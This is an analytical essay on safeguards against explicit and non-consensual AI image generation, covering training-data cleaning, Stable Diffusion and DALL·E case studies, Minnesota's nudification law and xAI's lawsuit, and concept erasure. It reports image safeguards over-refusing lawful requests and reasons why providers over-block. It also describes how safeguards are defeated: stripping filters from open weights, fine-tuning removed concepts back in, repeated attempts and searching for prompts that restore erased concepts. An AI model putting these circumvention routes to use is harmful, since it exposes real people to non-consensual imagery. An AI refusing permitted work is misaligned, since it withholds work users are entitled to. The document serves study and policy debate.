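Since a harmless-looking prompt can lead to an explicit picture, filtering prompts alone is inadequate. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* reports that researchers obtained gory and sometimes sexual pictures from OpenAI's chatbot without directly asking for them. The usual reply is that a check on the finished picture doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, and in OpenAI's test that check caught more than the prompt filter did. OpenAI also added safeguards without having to withdraw the model, but only after outsiders had found the problem and the BBC had asked about it. Grok is a worse example because users could still make it undress people in pictures after xAI had announced a fix. Being able to correct a filter quickly is of little use if the provider is slow to notice a failure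 or doesn't fix it everywhere users can reach the generator.

A stronger objection is that users can delete the filter, and supporters have no good answer to this when someone runs an open model at home. There, a filter protects only people who want it, such as a parent or a user who would rather not see nudity by accident. Supporters can note that many people use open models through websites and apps, where the operator controls the code and can keep the filter on. The European ban gives commercial operators a reason to do so, since it covers those who build such services as well as those who trained the model.

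A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control what others do with them. After reverse-engineering the first Stable Diffusion safety checker, Rando and colleagues concluded that carefully selecting the training images would probably prevent far more misuse than any output filter.

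## The case for cleaning the training data

Supporters of data cleaning argue that a model can't easily generate what was not in its training data. Users can delete a filter from an open model, and an erased concept may survive in the weights. But if a model never learned what a naked body looks like, there is nothing to recover, and someone who wants nudity from it has to find pictures and train it on them.

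The argument is stronger for real people than for nudity. A model can't infer one person's face from other people's faces, but it may be able to infer much of a naked body from images of swimwear, statues and bare arms.

There is also a practical reason to clean the data first. In *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, which describes the data behind its 2022 image generator, OpenAI explains that it can always teach a finished model something new but finds it much harder to make the model forget. A developer who is unsure about a picture should therefore leave it out.

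### Choosing which pictures to drop

Nobody can look through hundreds of millions of pictures, so a classifier has to do most of the work. OpenAI's procedure for sexual and violent pictures had five steps:

1. Define the category.
2. Collect a few hundred examples of pictures that do and don't belong in it.
3. Train a classifier on them, have people label pictures it finds difficult, and train it again.
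4. Score every picture in the collection and drop those above a chosen threshold.
5. Train the image generator on the rest.

In the third step, people first labelled pictures that the classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless. This reduced false alarms but did nothing about the explicit pictures the classifier missed. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled set, noted which explicit pictures they tended to miss, and searched the whole collection for similar ones.

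The threshold determines which mistakes the developer makes. Suppose a collection has 100 million pictures, of which 2 million are explicit, and the classifier scores each one from 0 (harmless) to 1 (explicit). With invented error rates, the choice might look like this:

| Drop pictures scoring above | Explicit pictures left in | Harmless pictures lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 7,840,000 |
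| 0.5 | 200,000 | 980,000 |
| 0.9 | 800,000 | 98,000 |

At the strictest threshold, about four in five of the pictures dropped from the training data are harmless. That error rate would be a serious fault in a filter on live requests, but it matters less in data cleaning because no user has requested those pictures. OpenAI chose a strict threshold for DALL·E 2 and dropped about 5% of its data, most of which broke none of its rules.

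Developers can skip the first three steps by using somebody else's scores. LAION, a non-profit that publishes huge collections of links to captioned web pictures, includes an NSFW score with its data. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes removing every picture that scored 0.2 or more from one curated LAION collection, which still left over 90% of them.

### What OpenAI lost along with the explicit pictures

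OpenAI was more drastic in its first attempt, described in *GLIDE* (2021). It removed every picture of a person it could find before training the public version of an early image generator. Its researchers set a classifier to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures containing people, then checked a separate batch of 1,024 pictures and found no misses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if one picture in a thousand had slipped through, a batch of that size would still show no misses about a third of the time. At that rate, the full collection of several hundred million would contain hundreds of thousands of pictures of people.

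The researchers tried to get the cleaned model to produce a recognisable human, but never succeeded. The model was also worse at drawing a recycling symbol and an orange triangle, though no filter had targeted either. They suspected that the smaller training set was the cause. When they paired the model with a version of CLIP trained on uncleaned data, it could produce some facial expressions, though people could already get similar results by combining public models.

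Few customers want a generator that can't draw people, so OpenAI kept pictures of people in DALL·E 2's training data and removed sexual and violent images. To test the filter, it trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The model trained on the filtered data generally produced less explicit material when asked for it.

The cleaned model also drew fewer women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the uncleaned model already favoured men, and the cleaned one drew men almost exclusively. The filter had made the word "woman" 14% rarer in the captions and "man" only 6% rarer. To explain this, OpenAI suggested that the web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifier itself may have been biased.

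OpenAI's remedy was to make some of the remaining pictures count for more. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats from an evenly split collection, a third of what remains is dogs, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. To do this without listing categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full or the cleaned collection, and gave each picture x the weight

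w(x) = P(full | x) / P(cleaned | x)

A picture with a 0.8 probability of coming from the full collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the changes for "woman" and "man" both shrank to about 1%. But if the filter removes every picture of some kind, such as photographs of breastfeeding, reweighting can't bring that kind back because no examples are left to weight.

OpenAI loosened its data filters for DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that this provided more training data and reduced the bias against generating images of women. Loosening the filters was less risky for OpenAI than for the developer of an open model, because users couldn't download DALL·E 3 and OpenAI had other safeguards around it.

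### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, published the model's weights, so it couldn't rely on filters in the same way. In November 2022 it released version 2.0, trained on data it had cleared of adult content with LAION's classifier. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* describes the reaction. Supporters of data cleaning hope that a model will be unable to generate what it wasn't shown in training. One user, quoted by Creative Bloq, complained about this in the new model, saying it "can't create something it has never seen before".

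The complaints about quality had some basis. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". It had evidently removed many images of clothed people along with those of naked ones. Within weeks, Stability AI trained the model further on less strictly filtered data and released the result as version 2.1, which it said improved anatomy and hands.

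Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 both still produced nudity. In the I2P tests, 2.0 produced about half as many nude pictures as version 1.4. The model card for 2.1, reproduced in Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*, describes the filtering as a partial mitigation. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites the inappropriate pictures that 2.1 still makes as evidence that data cleaning alone is insufficient.

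How people used the models may matter more than test scores. In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues counted fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, a site where hobbyists share models. The last column below is calculated from their counts and ratios.

| Original model | Explicit fine-tuned models | Explicit models per other model | Other fine-tuned models (approx.) |
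|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (cleaned) | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

The drop in the first column overstates the effect of data cleaning. Hobbyists also made about 99% fewer harmless models from 2.x, so most of the drop came from people avoiding that version for every purpose. The ratio is a fairer measure, and it fell by more than half. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design and the community's preferences may also have contributed.

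Stability AI is believed to have gone back to training on explicit pictures for SDXL, released in July 2023, although the model's technical report gave no details. If so, the cleaned version of Stable Diffusion had little lasting effect on what people could generate, because users who disliked it could keep using version 1.x and then move to SDXL.

### Abuse material in LAION-5B

Both early generations of Stable Diffusion were trained on data from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of links and captions. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) says that LAION-5B's creators had tried to remove child sexual abuse material by matching keywords and the digital fingerprints of known pictures. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection still contained such material.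 LAION withdrew the dataset and in 2024 published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B.

Developers still use the cleaned collection. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes early experiments on a version of it with new captions and no duplicates. But the re-release could not change models already trained on the original. Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion 1.x more than a year before Thiel's report, and people already had copies on their computers.

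### Children and adult nudity in one model

Even a perfect search for abuse material in the training data wouldn't solve the problem, because an image generator can combine things it has learned about separately. It can draw an astronaut riding a horse without having seen a picture of one, and it may be able to combine children and adult sexual activity in the same way. The child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing images of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

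Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI at the time, used a similar argument to defend Stable Diffusion 2.0. According to The Decoder, he held that one model shouldn't contain both children and explicit content. Stability AI kept images of children in the training data and tried to remove explicit ones.

Creţu and colleagues tested the opposite choice. They first compared more than 20 ways of finding children in a training set. For each kind of information a method could use, the table shows the method that found the most children in nearly 10,000 captioned pictures of people.

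| What the method examined | Pictures of children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

Adding captions to the search found another 6% of the pictures of children but more than tripled the share of other pictures wrongly flagged. Missing 6% would still leave millions of pictures of children in a collection of billions.

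They then trained models on cleaned and uncleaned data. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and measured how many attempts a user would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A persistent user can therefore overcome much of the protection. Cutting r from 50% to 10% raises the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success only from 5 to 29. In the experiment, a user of the cleaned models needed at most 12 attempts to be very likely to succeed, although the children looked at least six years older than those from the uncleaned models. Further training removed most of that protection, and it could restore a model's ability to generate children even after perfect filtering.

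Removing children from the training data also made harmless pictures worse. The models had trouble drawing playgrounds and were less likely to show a young woman when asked for a "woman" or "mother". Creţu and colleagues conclude that removing children gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open ones.

They chose to remove children partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define. For a general-purpose generator, removing adult material is probably still the better choice, since far more people want pictures of families than pornography. It isn't clear that removing adult material would work any better against a determined user, because results with glasses are a poor guide to how well a model can combine what it has learned into something it has never seen.

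### Famous faces

Pictures of a particular person are harder to find than explicit pictures, which tend to resemble one another. Photographs of a famous actress may share only her face, and they appear in news reports, film posters, fan pages and crowd scenes. A developer can remove every picture whose caption names her, but many pictures of her have captions that don't. Finding those requires face matching across the whole collection.

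An easier option is to keep the pictures and delete her name from the captions. The model could still learn her face, but a prompt with her name would be less likely to produce it. This loses the main advantage of data cleaning, because her likeness might remain in the weights for someone to recover.

There is some evidence that a model can't draw people who are missing from its training data. Creţu and colleagues confirmed that their models couldn't draw three actors from their names alone, since all three had become famous only after the training collections were complete. It is harder to keep a model from learning what an established star looks like, and there is little public evidence about removing a whole list of celebrities. Users found Stable Diffusion 2.0 much worse at drawing celebrities than its predecessor, but this may not be because celebrities were removed from its training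 data. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, attributes the change to the way the new version encoded data. Stability AI had switched to a different text encoder.

Removing a name also does nothing for someone whose photograph a user uploads or uses to train an add-on model.

### The same model with and without unsafe pictures

The versions of Stable Diffusion differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of cleaning. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model repeatedly and changed only the data. (Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX models.) They started with 7.94 million AI-generated pictures. The classifier LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of these as unsafe, and the researchers then either removed the flagged pictures or duplicated them to raise the percentage.

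Each finished model generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to provoke unsafe output. "Unsafe" covers nine categories, including violence and weapons, so the table also shows nudity and sexual content separately.

| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe output, all categories | Nudity | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 2.71% | 2.39% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 4.54% | 3.20% |
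| 5% | 25.5% | 5.06% | 3.70% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 5.07% | 3.88% |

Cleaning the original data reduced nudity by 40% and sexual content by 25%. Most of the difference in nudity appears once unsafe pictures make up 1.2% of the training data, so cutting their share from 9.6% to 5% would have almost no effect on nudity. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of the pictures from every model were unsafe, whatever its training data.

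The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 20.6% of the output was unsafe after training on the full collection, but 26.2% was unsafe after training on a collection of one million. This suggests that adding harmless pictures could help too. Friedrich and colleagues caution that a fixed amount of training repeats each unsafe picture more often when the collection is smaller.

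Standard measures of picture quality barely changed. This doesn't refute the complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.0, because the filter in this experiment removed only 1.2% of the pictures, while the one Creţu and colleagues used to remove children took out about 27% of each collection. The quality measures also don't assess anatomy specifically.

The first row contains the difficult result for supporters of data cleaning. The cleaned model was trained on no pictures that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe, yet one in six of the pictures it generated were classified as unsafe. The rate was much higher for prompts about nudity. A random sample of 4,000 prompts should have included about 400 from the nudity category, and 154 of those led a nearly finished version of the cleaned model to generate something unsafe.

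Unsafe training pictures that the filter missed account for little of the remaining unsafe output. Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training after removing every picture that any of four classifiers had flagged, and 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. When they used real photographs instead of AI-generated ones and filtered them with LlavaGuard alone, 23.1% was unsafe. They infer that the model combines parts it learned from safe pictures into unsafe ones.

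Some of the remainder may be measurement error. A quarter of the way through training, the cleaned model scored around 30%, about twice its final rate. It had seen nothing unsafe and presumably still drew badly, so LlavaGuard may be flagging some malformed bodies. The classifiers also flagged anywhere from 1.2% to 12.8% of the same training pictures, so a developer's claim to have removed all unsafe material is hard to interpret unless the classifier is named.

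Replacing the text encoder with one trained to suppress unsafe meanings reduced the cleaned model's rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. But fine-tuning on about 3,000 attractive, harmless pictures, which wasn't intended to undo the cleaning, raised the cleaned model's rate to 25.3%, compared with 26.6% for the model trained on the original data. This shrank the advantage of cleaning from 4 percentage points to 1.3. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the model better at producing images in general, including unsafe ones.

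### What developers of open models disclose

*Haste Makes Waste?* notes that developers usually don't describe their training data in detail. *HiDream-I1* (2025), the report on an open image generator, gives more detail than many. The generator's developers removed pictures flagged by an existing LAION classifier, then applied separate filters for watermarks and poor quality.

Video developers disclose even less. Kamachee and colleagues examined the English-language reports on ten popular families of open video models and found that only the report on Alibaba's Wan mentioned removing explicit material. Wan's developers wrote one sentence on the subject, saying that they had filtered all the training data by NSFW score. The developers of CogVideoX said in an email that they had done some filtering, but didn't specify how. The developers of the other eight families may also have cleaned their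 data, but outsiders can't tell.

Wan's filter can't have been much of an obstacle to making explicit models. On Civitai and a site that archives its models, Wan accounted for 62% of the search results for explicit video models and 41% of the results for other video models. Alibaba didn't answer the researchers' request for details.

Some evidence suggests that developers of image generators filter nudity. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026. Overall unsafe output rose by about six percentage points a year, with the steepest increases in hate and self-harm, but nudity stayed flat. They think developers may be removing sexual material while paying less attention to other unsafe content.

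Developers also have reason to be wary of filters in general. MOSS-Image's developers tried an additional filter based on simple properties such as the brightness and shape of the picture. The filter was unrelated to nudity, but the model's score for drawing legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12. They dropped the filter and kept the wider range of pictures.

### The price of cleaning, and of cleaning again

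Careful labelling takes a lot of computing. Creţu and colleagues needed eight high-end GPUs for nine days to search 34 million pictures for children. At that speed, searching the 2.32 billion pictures used to train the first Stable Diffusion would take about 117,000 GPU-hours, or more than 13 years on a single GPU. Simple nudity classifiers need much less computing but make different mistakes.

Fixing a problem found after training also means paying to retrain the model. Chen and colleagues treat data cleaning as a form of concept erasure but left it out of their main comparison because of that cost. Retraining may suit a company that was already about to build a new model, but it is an impractical way to handle a complaint from a woman who finds her likeness in the model's output.

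Users can also restore the missing material by fine-tuning the model, as Mostaque told critics of Stable Diffusion 2.0 they could do with explicit content. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will always defeat data cleaning, but argue that cleaning still reduces harm because a user has to train the model before misusing it. However, only one person has to do that training, since everybody else can download the fine-tuned model.

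## The case for suppressing less

Data cleaning, concept erasure and most filters act on what a picture shows. Critics of broad suppression think this is the wrong test, because a naked breast can appear in pornography, a cancer leaflet, a guide to breastfeeding or a copy of a Renaissance painting. Most such pictures are lawful, and a safeguard that targets the body part will block some of them even when it works as intended.

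The critics disagree about how much suppression should remain. Some want none in the generator, which they regard as a general tool, like a camera. They would rely instead on laws that punish people who misuse it. Others accept safeguards against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and object only to broader suppression. Both groups would allow explicit pictures of invented adults, but if a user uploaded a stranger's photograph and asked for a nude, only the second group would have the generator refuse. The first would let it comply and have the police deal with the user.

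### What broad suppression stops

The case for suppressing less is strongest for images of invented adults. An art student practising figure drawing, a nurse preparing a leaflet and a novelist illustrating a love scene may all want a picture of a naked person who doesn't exist. Such a picture exposes no real person, so the provider's reasons for refusing it are mostly commercial.

A company is free to refuse for such reasons. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech from governments, not private firms, so users have no constitutional claim against a provider that refuses them. But for an illustrator who depends on one of the big services, the provider's rules can be as restrictive as an obscenity law, and there is no court to appeal to.

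Satire and news pictures raise a different problem, because they depict real people who may not want to be depicted. Requiring consent works well for nudes, but requiring it for every likeness would let a politician veto a cartoon. Blocking all politicians' names is no better, since it stops caricatures as well as fake endorsements.

Average refusal rates can hide much higher rates for some kinds of acceptable request. In OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, the full set of safeguards refused 0.7% of acceptable everyday requests but 11.6% of the testers' acceptable requests for erotic content. If a sex educator needs 20 pictures and each request has an independent chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is about 13% at the lower rate and 92% at the higher one. The testers were probing the limits of the rules, so an educator may be refused less often than they were.

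Safeguards can also treat women's bodies more strictly than men's, partly because of the rules they follow. The European Union's list of intimate parts includes exposed female breasts but not male ones, so a classifier that followed it perfectly would flag a topless woman and pass a topless man. That distinction makes sense in a law against sexual abuse, because such abuse mostly targets women, but it makes much less sense for a drawing of an invented mother feeding her baby. Classifier errors can add to the difference, and OpenAI gave them as one explanation for the loss of images of women from DALL·E 2's training data.

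Filters can make equally arbitrary errors with political pictures. The first Stable Diffusion safety checker, for example, treated a picture of Donald Trump in a swimsuit differently from one of Joe Biden.

### Minnesota's House File 1606

The most important legal test of these arguments so far concerns a Minnesota law against undressing tools. The state House passed the bill, House File 1606, by 132 votes to 1, and the Senate passed it by 65 to 0 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt*, 2026). Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August.

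The law applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. They must not let users "nudify" a picture or video of an identifiable person, which the law defines by two conditions:

- The new picture shows an intimate part that the original did not.
- It is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe the part belongs to that individual.

The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's criminal code on sexual offences, which covers the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. It makes the companies that provide the tools liable, not individual users. Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows a violation. Victims can also sue for damages.

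The ban does not cover work that depends on human skill, which the Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 1606* defines as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a human creator. The state's example is editing a picture in Photoshop. It is less clear whether someone who spends an afternoon refining prompts would qualify, since the definition includes "directing" the output.

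The law has no exception for consent or for art, medicine, education, journalism or politics. It also imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable even if it did not know about the picture or intend it.

Critics compare it with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's Supreme Court upheld in *Casillas* in 2020. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, argues that the court had given legislators a model for a constitutional law and they ignored it. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, makes this argument even though he thinks people should shun undressing apps.

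| | Earlier law on sharing private images | House File 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The person who shares the picture | The company whose tool makes it |
| Consent | Prevents liability | Makes no difference |
| State of mind | Must share intentionally, and have reason to know the person expected privacy | Irrelevant |
| Sharing | Required | Not required |
| Exemptions | Seven, including medical treatment, public interest, science and education | None for such purposes |

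### xAI goes to court

xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Two days later it asked the federal court in Minnesota for an emergency order to block enforcement. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law.

xAI then sought a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for the duration of the case. On 18 August the US Justice Department filed a statement that took no side on the injunction but, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, argued that the Minnesota law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

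Frank refused the injunction on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". He again relied on the delay, which he took as a sign that xAI did not really fear irreparable harm. MPR News (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues complex and left the First Amendment question for later in the case.

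Masnick objects to this reasoning in a later article, *Judge* (2026). He argues that three months is a normal time to take to prepare a challenge to a new law, and that the plaintiffs in the Supreme Court precedent Frank cited had waited six years. The state reasonably pointed out that opponents of another Minnesota law due to take effect on the same day, a ban on prediction markets, had sued early enough for the court to rule before August. The dispute over timing is separate from whether the law restricts too much speech.

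xAI appealed the same day, and Frank also declined to suspend the law during the appeal. Then, on 2 October, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit did suspend it. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) describes the order as a single sentence with no reasons. An injunction of this kind often suggests that judges see some merit in an appeal, but without reasons it is impossible to tell which of xAI's arguments they found persuasive. Kosseff described the appeal as still under review in early November, and expects it to help settle what a company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable.

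Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the law had already changed Grok in the state before the court suspended it in September.

### How much speech does the Minnesota law restrict?

US courts apply different standards to laws that affect speech. A law that restricts speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. A law that regulates something else and affects speech only incidentally need only pass intermediate scrutiny, which it fails if it burdens substantially more speech than necessary.

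xAI calls the law a content-based ban, since whether a picture is illegal depends on what it shows. The state replies that the law regulates a tool's function, and that xAI has no speech of its own at stake because users create the pictures. It also argues that xAI can't speak for those users, having banned them from undressing real people and sued some who did.

xAI is asking the court to strike down the whole law rather than one use of it. To succeed on free-speech grounds, it has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The state answered xAI's specific complaints in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

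| xAI's objection | Minnesota's reply |
|---|---|
| The law covers pictures without nudity, such as shirtless men | The harm lies in exposing what a person chose to cover in the original |
| It has no exception for political, medical, artistic or similar value | People can make such pictures with other tools, and parody isn't realistic enough to count |
| It covers pictures made with consent | A consenting adult can take a real nude photograph |
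| A company is liable without knowledge or intent | xAI knows how to identify misuse but hasn't stopped it |
| It covers pictures that nobody shares | The harm happens when the tool makes the picture and gives it to the user |
| Laws against sharing restrict less speech | Those laws act only after the harm |

The reply about parody is weak because the law's test is whether viewers would believe that the body part belongs to the person. They could believe that a politician's bare chest is real while understanding that the scene is a joke. The state's brief is also inconsistent. It describes parody as fully exempt, but it accepts xAI's example of a male politician as a shirtless strongman only if somebody makes the picture without an automatic undressing tool.

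The reply about consent doesn't cover every case either. A woman considering breast reconstruction might upload a clothed photograph to see a likely result, and she can't photograph a body she doesn't yet have. The American legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, whom Masnick quotes, gives a more ordinary example. If she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked Grok to put her in a bikini, producing the image would break the law.

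The bikini example also shows why legislators might want a broad law. Minnesota confirms in its brief that the law applies when a tool puts a fully clothed person in a Speedo, but not when a swimmer was already wearing one. The law can therefore cover the kind of picture that made Grok notorious, which the EU's ban appears to leave out. Removing inner thighs and male chests from the definition would allow more harmless pictures, but also more humiliating ones. An exception for consent would be a better way to allow Tewson's picture, because it would still protect the stranger.

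Neither side has shown how many lawful pictures the law would stop. In its complaint, xAI lists 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and 244 arrests in 2026. The state cites these figures as proof that existing laws are insufficient, and notes that xAI gave no comparable count of lawful pictures. That matters under the legal test, but the figures cover misuse of Grok in general, so they don't show how often a request covered by this law is harmless.

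### Why uncertain duties lead to over-blocking

Even a provider that wants to allow lawful pictures may find it too risky. Suppose a picture earns the provider $0.05, and a forbidden one would cost it $500,000. On these invented terms, it pays to refuse whenever

p · L > v

where p is the probability that the picture is forbidden, L the expected penalty if it is, and v the value of the picture. If every violation led to the full penalty, the provider would refuse at any risk above one in ten million. In practice a regulator would catch very few violations. If only one in a thousand led to the full penalty, L would fall to $500 and the limit would be one in 10,000. The provider would still have a financial reason to refuse pictures that were almost certainly lawful.

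Strict liability makes this worse because good safeguards are no defence. A vague standard has a similar effect, since the provider can't tell in advance which safeguards will be enough. Kosseff's question about state of mind also matters to users, because a provider liable only for pictures it knows about has less reason to refuse doubtful requests.

Laws on election deepfakes, which mostly show clothed politicians, raise similar concerns. One Minnesota law threatens criminal penalties for some of these deepfakes. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein told Fortune that such penalties give social networks "an incentive to take down anything that might be a deepfake". In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates when users reported them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law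 Struck by Judge* (2025).

A legal exemption for parody may not remove the incentive. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, challenged Minnesota's election law after posting parody advertisements for Kamala Harris. According to the Southeastern Legal Foundation, an Eighth Circuit panel held that he could not sue because his videos were parodies. But his original post had "Parody" in its title, and some people reposted the video without that word. A filter may have only the video, without the history that a court has time to examine.

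In Europe, civil-society groups made related objections to the new ban on non-consensual intimate images before it took effect. *The AI Omnibus* (2026) is a joint position from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, and others including Amnesty International, Access Now and ARTICLE 19. The groups call the harm "real and severe" and want any ban limited to non-consensual abuse and child sexual abuse material. They worry that broad concepts of intimacy will encourage over-filtering and affect sex workers, consensual adult expression, and information about sexual and reproductive health.

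The groups also argue that the text focuses on identifiable people and body parts when the real issue is consent. This is hard to defend as a reading of the law, since the ban covers only material made without consent, but it is more convincing as a prediction about filters, which can't tell whether the person agreed. A provider that must prevent non-consensual nudes of real people may find it simplest to block all nudes of real people, including a sex worker's pictures of herself.

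Their paper gives no evidence of how much lawful material providers have removed, and could hardly have done so in June, six months before the ban applied. The groups also object to how the ban became law. The AI Act already had a procedure for proposing new prohibitions, but legislators added this one to a package meant to simplify existing rules and, in the groups' view, did so without properly consulting the people affected.

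### Open models and other people's changes

The uncertainty is greatest for developers who publish their weights, because they can't correct the copies that other people have downloaded. EDRi and its partners therefore say that liability should not arise "simply because a general-purpose system can technically be jailbroken, adapted or misused". They also worry about researchers and security testers, who may need to produce forbidden output to check whether a safeguard works.

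The EU text partly addresses these concerns through its conditions on technical modification and adequate safeguards. EDRi and its partners accept that these distinctions matter in theory but remain cautious because much depends on how regulators apply them.

Minnesota's strict liability could be harder on developers of open models, if courts decide that a developer still "owns or controls" software after somebody else downloads it. A large company might geoblock the state or pay for legal advice. A volunteer would have fewer choices, and the safest would be to remove all nudity from the training data or not publish the model. Either choice would affect users everywhere, including where the pictures are legal.

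A developer who publishes a general model with reasonable safeguards can fairly make this argument when blamed for a stranger's modifications, but not one who publishes a model that undresses women on request without any modification.

### The reply from victims and legislators

Supporters of the bans think the harm to the people depicted outweighs the loss of a few pictures. In February 2026 three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they knew and trusted had used AI to make sexual pictures of them and dozens of other women. Jessica Guistolise said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account. Molly Kelly was six months pregnant when she found out, and stopped going to work because she didn't know where the pictures were. Megan Hurley, who had never taken a nude photograph of herself, missed two months of work and went into debt while trying to recover and help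 identify the other women.

Their experience undermines the usual advice to be careful about what one posts, and explains why legislators wanted to act against the tools. A victim can ask a platform to remove a picture only if she finds it, and can sue its maker only if she knows who that is. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told legislators that more than half of victims don't know who made the picture. In its brief, Minnesota compares laws against sharing to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

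The scale of the problem supports the same argument. RAINN cited an estimate that one social media site's image tool produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in its first 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The attorney general's office identifies the tool as Grok. Many of these images may not break either law, but even if only a small fraction did, victims and courts could not realistically deal with them one at a time.

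Supporters of the EU's ban can also argue that it doesn't affect most of the expression critics value. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people without their consent, so it gives providers no direct reason to block a nude of an invented person, an anatomical drawing, an illustrated adult novel or an ordinary political cartoon. When a hosted service refuses those, the cause is more likely to be its own policy or an inaccurate filter, so critics who want such pictures allowed have a stronger case against the companies than against the EU.

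The case for suppressing less is weaker for uploaded photographs of real people, because the lawful uses are fewer and often have substitutes, and wrongly allowing an image can injure someone who never used the service. Here the case depends on the details of liability. Adding a consent exception to Minnesota's law might change little by itself, because a provider that can't verify consent would keep refusing to avoid the penalty. Making companies liable only for pictures they know about would remove that pressure, but it would also reward them for not looking. Under the EU's approach, regulators judge whether a provider's safeguards were good enough. This avoids both problems, but only if they clearly define "good enough" and count wrongful refusals as a defect.

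## Is an erased concept gone or only hidden?

If a model draws a clothed figure when someone asks for a nude, it may have lost the ability to draw nudes, or it may still have the ability but no longer connect it with the word. The difference matters most for models with open weights. Their users have the whole file and can look for other ways to reach the concept or train the model further, so whatever remains in the weights is available to them.

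In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues claimed that access to the weights would not help anyone get round their erasure method. Researchers have tested this claim extensively because, if erasure only hides a concept, a developer who publishes the "erased" model also publishes the concept.

### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Kevin Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025; not the Lu who led the work on MACE) describe two things an erasure method might do in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* It might teach the model to steer away from the concept. A prompt for a church, for example, would no longer push the picture towards one, but the network could still draw a church if something else pushed it there. Or the method might destroy the knowledge itself. The prompt may then still push towards a church, but the network can no longer draw one and draws something similar instead.

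An ordinary test can't show whether an erased concept is gone or only hidden. A diffusion model produces a coherent picture even when the prompt is a string of random letters, so if it responds to a prompt for a church with a coherent picture of something else, that doesn't show that the concept is gone.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues therefore used several kinds of test on each erased model:

- an automatic search for an input that brings the concept back;
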